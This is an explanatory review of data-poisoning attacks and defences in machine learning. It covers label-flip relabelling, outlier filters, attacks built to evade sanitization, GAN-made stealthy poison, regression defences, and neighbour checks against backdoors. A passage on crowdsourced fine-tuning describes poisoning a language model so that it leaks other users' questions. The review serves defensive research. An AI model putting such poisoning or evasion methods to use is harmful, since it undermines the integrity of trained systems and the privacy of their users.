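Relabelling also makes mistakes where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expect it to mislabel a similar fraction of genuine points in each class, so the errors roughly cancel and the boundary stays where it was. This is plausible for two classes of similar size and spread but can fail when one class is much rarer.

Suppose there is no attack, and 30% of the emails in a region are spam and 70% are good. If the points are well mixed, a vote of 11 neighbours comes out as "good" about 92% of the time. Relabelling would then change about 28 of every 30 spam emails to "good", but only five or six of every 70 good emails to "spam". These errors balance overall only if there is a similar region where spam is the majority. When spam is rare everywhere, there may be no such region, and relabelling could remove much of the class that the filter exists to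 catch.

The experiments don't test this properly, because the smaller class made up 37% of BreastCancer, 40% of Spambase and 48% of the MNIST digits. According to *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), people who use Wilson's method on unequal classes usually delete only points of the larger class, to avoid losing rare examples whose neighbours are mostly common ones. *Geometric Manifold Rectification for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) deletes a point of the smaller class only if its neighbours give more than 70% confidence in the larger one, and skips cleaning altogether if the smaller class has fewer than 10 examples. Such rules would need care in a defence against poisoning, because an attacker could flip points to the smaller class's label, which the rules protect.

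### Other classifiers and other features

The experiments used only linear classifiers, which have little ability to fit an isolated wrong label, so a few evenly spread errors may not harm them much. The same errors may do more harm to a flexible model, which can bend its boundary around individual points.

Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019), in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*, tested the defence with a convolutional neural network on three collections of Android apps. They used a different attack, which clusters the data to select the labels to flip. With relabelling, average accuracy was about 80%, 79% and 77% on the three collections, compared with 95%, 97.6% and 98.5% for the better of their own two defences. In one of the hardest cases, relabelling reduced the share of malware that the network missed from 49% to 39%, while their own defence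 reduced it to 2%. They attribute relabelling's weaker results to overlap between the classes, where nearby apps may be harmless or malicious.

The comparison is a somewhat uncertain warning. Taheri and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and at one point they attribute the rival's speed to selecting and changing labels at random, which it doesn't do. Their result also doesn't separate the effect of the neural network from the effects of the attack and the data.

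*Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* (2024) reports a more favourable result from using a neighbour vote to repair randomly flipped labels in data on web addresses. On one data set with 5% of labels flipped, the method restored 40 labels, and a random forest's training accuracy rose from 95.19% to 100%. But the neighbours came from the original clean data, which the defender could have used for training instead, and training accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on unseen addresses.

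The choice of distance also matters, because Euclidean distance gives more weight to features with larger numerical ranges. The relabelling paper doesn't say whether the features were rescaled. It notes that other distances would work, such as the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two points differ. When every feature is 0 or 1, Euclidean and Hamming distance rank neighbours identically.

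For images and other complex data, later methods often compare examples through features that a neural network learned. If the network learned from the poisoned labels, those features may already reflect the poison. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a method for identifying radio transmitters, therefore learns its features without labels before checking whether neighbours' labels agree. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that the choice of features largely determines how well such a check works. Most of these methods discard suspect examples, but *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) also corrects them, using similarity between examples.

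Paudice and colleagues left two harder kinds of attack to future work. In one, the attacker accepts less damage to make the flips harder to detect. In the other, the attacker coordinates the flipped points towards the same goal, and the researchers expected that detecting them would take more advanced techniques.

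## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Neither of the 2018 papers tests its defence against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew about the outlier filter would have no reason to place poison far from the genuine data, and one who knew about k-NN relabelling would avoid label flips that the neighbouring points would correct. Avoiding the most conspicuous poison reduces the damage an attacker can do, and later work has measured by how much.

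### Poison that gets past five filters

Later in 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied attackers who plan around a filter, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean training set, and knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure. The learner was a linear support vector machine. Before training, the defender removed the 5% of each class that a filter ranked as most anomalous. The researchers tried five filters, one at a time, which ranked points by:

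- distance from the centre of their class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres
- training loss under a model fitted to all the data
- distance from a lower-dimensional space that captures most of the variation in the data
- distance to the fifth nearest neighbour.

An attack counted as successful only if it raised the test error considerably against every filter. On Enron, a set of 4,137 training emails, about 124 poison emails raised the error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks tested got past the filters.

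A little poison can do so much harm because learners minimise a substitute for their number of mistakes, such as the hinge loss. This loss has no upper limit, so one badly fitted poison point can outweigh many genuine ones. If a learner could directly minimise its number of mistakes, an attacker who controlled a share $\varepsilon$ of the data could add at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ to the error on the training set. For 3% poison that is about three percentage points, but the error on Enron rose by 21.

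### Clustered poison and poison that looks normal

The attacks use two separate techniques: clustering the poisoned points and keeping them within the range that the filters accept. Only one of these threatens the Imperial filter.

An attacker can defeat the neighbour-distance filter, which looks for isolated points, by clustering the poison points. The filter counts poison points as neighbours, so six placed at almost the same spot each have five close neighbours and appear ordinary, however far they are from the genuine data. The Imperial filter measures distance only to trusted examples, so clustering doesn't make the poison points appear any closer. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang point out this difference, but they didn't test the Imperial filter.

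Under fairly general conditions, the attacker can also cluster the poison points without reducing the damage they do. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, the researchers proved that an attacker can match any result of many different poison points with copies of just two, one per class. The proof assumes that the filter's limits are fixed and that the accepted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker could add a little random noise to each copy.

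Filters based on class centres are harder to fool by clustering poison points, since 3% poison can barely move a centre. The attacker instead looks for the most harmful positions that the filter still accepts, so each poison point looks no more unusual than some genuine points. The poison can gather at the edge of the accepted region and pull the decision boundary in one direction, while the few genuine points there pull it in different directions.

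Trusted data don't remove this threat. In one version of the attack on the Enron dataset, the attacker calculated the filters' limits from clean data and never updated them. This version was only a few percentage points weaker than one that tracked how the poison shifted the limits, so most of the attack's success came from poison that passed a nearly unchanged filter.

The Imperial filter has to accept unusual points too, because a retention percentile of 99 keeps nearly all the genuine data. When it uses k-th neighbour distance, it also scores each point separately, so a position that passes once will pass every time, and the attacker can add many near copies there. How much harm this allows is unclear. Distance to trusted neighbours follows the shape of a class more closely than distance from its centre does, so it may leave the attacker fewer places to put damaging poison.

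How much harm the attack can do also depends on the data. At up to 3% poison, it had almost no effect on the 1s and 7s from MNIST. Paudice and colleagues tested their filter on the same pair of digits, so their MNIST results are weak evidence about how well it works on harder data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang suspect that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate.

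An attacker who controls the features and stays within the filter's limits can do far more damage than one who only flips labels. Flipped examples equal to 3% of the Enron data raised the error by only two percentage points, even when the distance-from-centre filter was the only defence. Random flips did more harm than the optimal attack in the Imperial group's filtered tests on Spambase, but that was because the optimal attack ignored the filter.

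Label flipping can still be harmful in other settings. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied distributed learning, in which several machines supply data for each training step. Their attacker has full knowledge of the model's current state and chooses new labels to flip at every step. Flipping 5% of the labels in this way could severely reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

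Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also found that a stronger penalty on the weights generally made their attacks more harmful when the defender used the distance-from-centre filter. Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model can't fit both the poison and the genuine data, so it fits the genuine data less well. But the Imperial group found in its 2023 paper on tuning this penalty that a stronger one reduced the harm. The two groups used different attacks, so tuning the penalty on trusted data may not help against poison designed to pass a filter.

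### The group's own test of the outlier filter

A year later, the Imperial group tested its filter against less conspicuous poison. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) introduced pGAN, which trains a neural network to generate poison. A generative adversarial net normally has two parts, a generator that produces artificial examples and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. pGAN adds a copy of the classifier under attack. The generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones and that increase the classifier's error.

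A stealth weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between these aims. At 1 the generator is trained only to imitate genuine data, and at 0 only to cause errors. The weight's symbol, α, also stands for the retention percentile in the 2018 paper, but the two quantities are unrelated.

pGAN's attacker knows the training data and the classifier, but the generator trains against its own discriminator and not against the filter. This makes pGAN a test of stealthy poison in general, and an attacker who planned around the filter itself might do better.

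In the main test, a neural network had to tell 3s from 5s, and the poison was artificial images labelled 5. The defender had 500 trusted images of each digit and used the repeated-sampling version of the filter, with the same settings as in 2018. At retention percentiles of 95 and 90, the filter rejected about 5% and 10% of the genuine images, as intended. When the stealth weight was 0.1 or more, it rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images, so filtering slightly increased the proportion of poison in the training set.

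Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator rarely produces points in the sparse outer regions of the data, where a distance filter makes most of its rejections. The poison was therefore more typical of its class, by the filter's measure, than many real 5s. Even at a stealth weight of 0, the filter didn't reject much of it. The researchers suggest this is because 3s and 5s are so alike that an image resembling a 3 is still close to the genuine 5s.

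With the filter in place and a stealth weight of 0.1, 40% poison raised the error from 2.5% to more than 12%. Higher weights led to less damage. The attack needed a lot of poison. It replaced genuine 5s, so in a training set with equal numbers of each digit, four out of every five images labelled 5 were fake. Stealth seems to have made the attack much less damaging. In the 2018 tests without a filter, a smaller share of poison from the optimal attack did far more damage, though with a different classifier and an easier pair of digits.

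In an illustration with two features and a linear classifier, the poison had very little effect once the attacker gave any weight to stealth. The attack did less damage on photographs of sneakers and ankle boots than on the digits, even though the classifier's error without poison was higher, at 4.75%. The harm stealthy poison can do therefore depends on more than how well the classifier separates the classes.

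More training data also reduced the damage. With 20% poison, the gap between the poisoned and the clean classifier narrowed as the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They warn that this applies to attacks meant to cause errors of any kind, and that an attacker who wants one particular error can still succeed with a large training set.

Their last experiment shows this with a classifier trained on 10,000 images of all ten digits. The attacker wanted the classifier to label 3s as 5s. With 4% of the training data poisoned, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. An operator who monitored only the overall error could easily miss the attack. However, 4% is 400 images, which is a lot compared with the roughly 1,000 genuine examples of each digit.

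Some attackers don't need to cause errors, which makes it easier for them to produce poison that looks ordinary. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the attacker contributes examples that train a language model to reveal questions submitted by other users. The best anomaly filter in that study missed most of the poison and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poison with the share of poison that the filter flags, and a perfect filter scores 1.

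### Stealthy attacks on regression

The group returned to stealthy poison in January 2026, this time in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Two of the 2018 authors, Muñoz-González and Lupu, wrote the paper with Javier Carnerero-Cano and Phillippa Spencer. The attacker again balances damage against the risk of detection, but the scale is reversed, so α = 1 now means all damage and no stealth. The attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues wanted to see whether one stealthy attack could get past several defences without being tailored to any of them.

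They tested three defences. TRIM repeatedly selects the training points that the model fits best and retrains on those. SEVER discards points that would change the model in unusual ways. Huber regression keeps all the points but limits the influence of large errors. The four data sets covered loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The share of poisoned points went up to 45%, which the researchers consider realistic for sensor networks, where many devices come from the same supplier and have the same flaws.

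The researchers measured each defence by how much it reduced the model's squared error compared with no defence. When the attacker gave most of the weight to stealth (α = 0.1), most of the defences made the model worse. When the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only if less than about 15% of the data was poison.

TRIM assumes that the poison fits the model worse than the genuine data do. With enough poison, the model moves so far towards it that the genuine points have the larger errors, and TRIM discards genuine points instead. In a small artificial example, this happened at around 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the number of poisoned points.

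The settings may account for some of the harm. TRIM and SEVER require the user to set in advance how many points to discard, and the researchers chose 40% in every case because they were testing attacks of up to 45%. When only 10% of the data are poisoned, a defence with this setting discards a third of the genuine points even if it catches all the poison.

The paper's own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of the amount of poison or any trusted data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each prediction as well as a single best guess. The variance of the prediction at a point $x$ is

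$$\sigma^2(x) = \hat{\beta}^{-1} + x^{T}\Sigma x$$

where $\hat{\beta}^{-1}$ is the estimated noise in the data and the second term reflects uncertainty about the model's weights. BayesClean discards points that lie too many standard deviations from their predicted value. Poison that doesn't follow the same pattern as the genuine data tends to raise the noise estimate. This widens the accepted range, so the defence is less likely to throw out genuine points just because the poison has shifted the model.

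BayesClean was about as good as the other defences against small amounts of poison when the attacker ignored stealth. Once poison exceeded 20–30% of the data, it was better than most of them, whether or not the attacker tried to avoid detection. The experiments kept only points within half a standard deviation of the prediction. This threshold is strict, because only about 38% of genuine points would be kept if their errors followed a normal distribution with the estimated spread. However, the formulas in the paper are looser than this description, because they compare absolute values and barely limit how far a point can fall below a positive prediction.

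One defence in the comparison, DUTI, did use trusted data. It looks for the training points that most affect the error on a trusted set about 3% the size of the training set. It performed well on three of the four data sets and poorly on house prices, where the trusted set had only eight examples. This is some evidence that a small trusted set can help against stealthy poison, though DUTI uses it quite differently from the outlier filter.

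The study included neither of the 2018 defences, and its attacker didn't know about BayesClean. An attacker who did could keep the poison inside the range BayesClean accepts, so the results don't show how well it would work against an adaptive attacker.

### Neighbour checks on labels

K-NN relabelling counts labels from the untrusted training set, so an attacker who flips the labels of several points close together can outvote the genuine labels around them. If the attacker can change only labels, they have to find genuine examples that already lie close together. They can also flip points near the decision boundary, where the neighbours' labels are already mixed, but each of these flips usually does less harm.

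The features the check uses also matter. In October 2026, Dey and Islam studied a label-flipping attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker wanted to install a backdoor, which makes the model choose a particular class whenever an image contains a trigger pattern. With 3% of the labels flipped, the model assigned 99.7% of the triggered images from one class to the attacker's chosen class, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

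One of the checks Dey and Islam tested scores each image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. This is similar to the vote in k-NN relabelling, but they delete the suspicious images instead of correcting their labels. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

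| Features used to find neighbours, dog-to-cat attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The check was barely better than guessing on the poisoned network's features, because the network had moved the flipped dogs towards the cats as it learned the false labels, so their new neighbours' labels matched the false ones. The last row confirms that the problem lies in the poisoned labels and not in the network, but it isn't a practical defence, since a defender with clean labels wouldn't need the check.

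The original relabelling experiments avoided this problem, because they measured distance between the data's own features, which flipped labels can't change.

Better detection didn't reliably make the retrained model safer. On two of the four class pairs, an established method called Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than a check that compares each image with the average of its class. But on the dog-to-cat attack, it left the backdoor working 2.6 times as often as that check did. AUROC measures the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the examples at the top, so a method can rank well overall and still miss the flipped labels that matter most. Dey and Islam conclude that a defence should be judged by the model trained on the data it keeps. By that standard, Paudice and colleagues were right to report the final classifier's test error for relabelling.

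The class-average check protected best against attackers who didn't know about it, but it was the first to fail against an attacker who knew. This adaptive attacker had the defender's features and scoring code, and used them to choose which labels to flip. The attacker couldn't choose the new class for each flipped image, so one who could might do more damage.

A stealthy attacker also had more labels available to flip when the two classes were similar. Dey and Islam used the DINOv2 features and the clean labels to count these flips for each pair of classes. The count was highest for dogs relabelled as cats, at 265, and zero for trucks relabelled as deer. The class-average check removed the backdoor completely in the truck-to-deer case but left about a quarter of the attack in place on the three other pairs tested, all of which had counts above zero. The link between the count and the check's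 success is still tentative because the experiment included only one pair with a count of zero.
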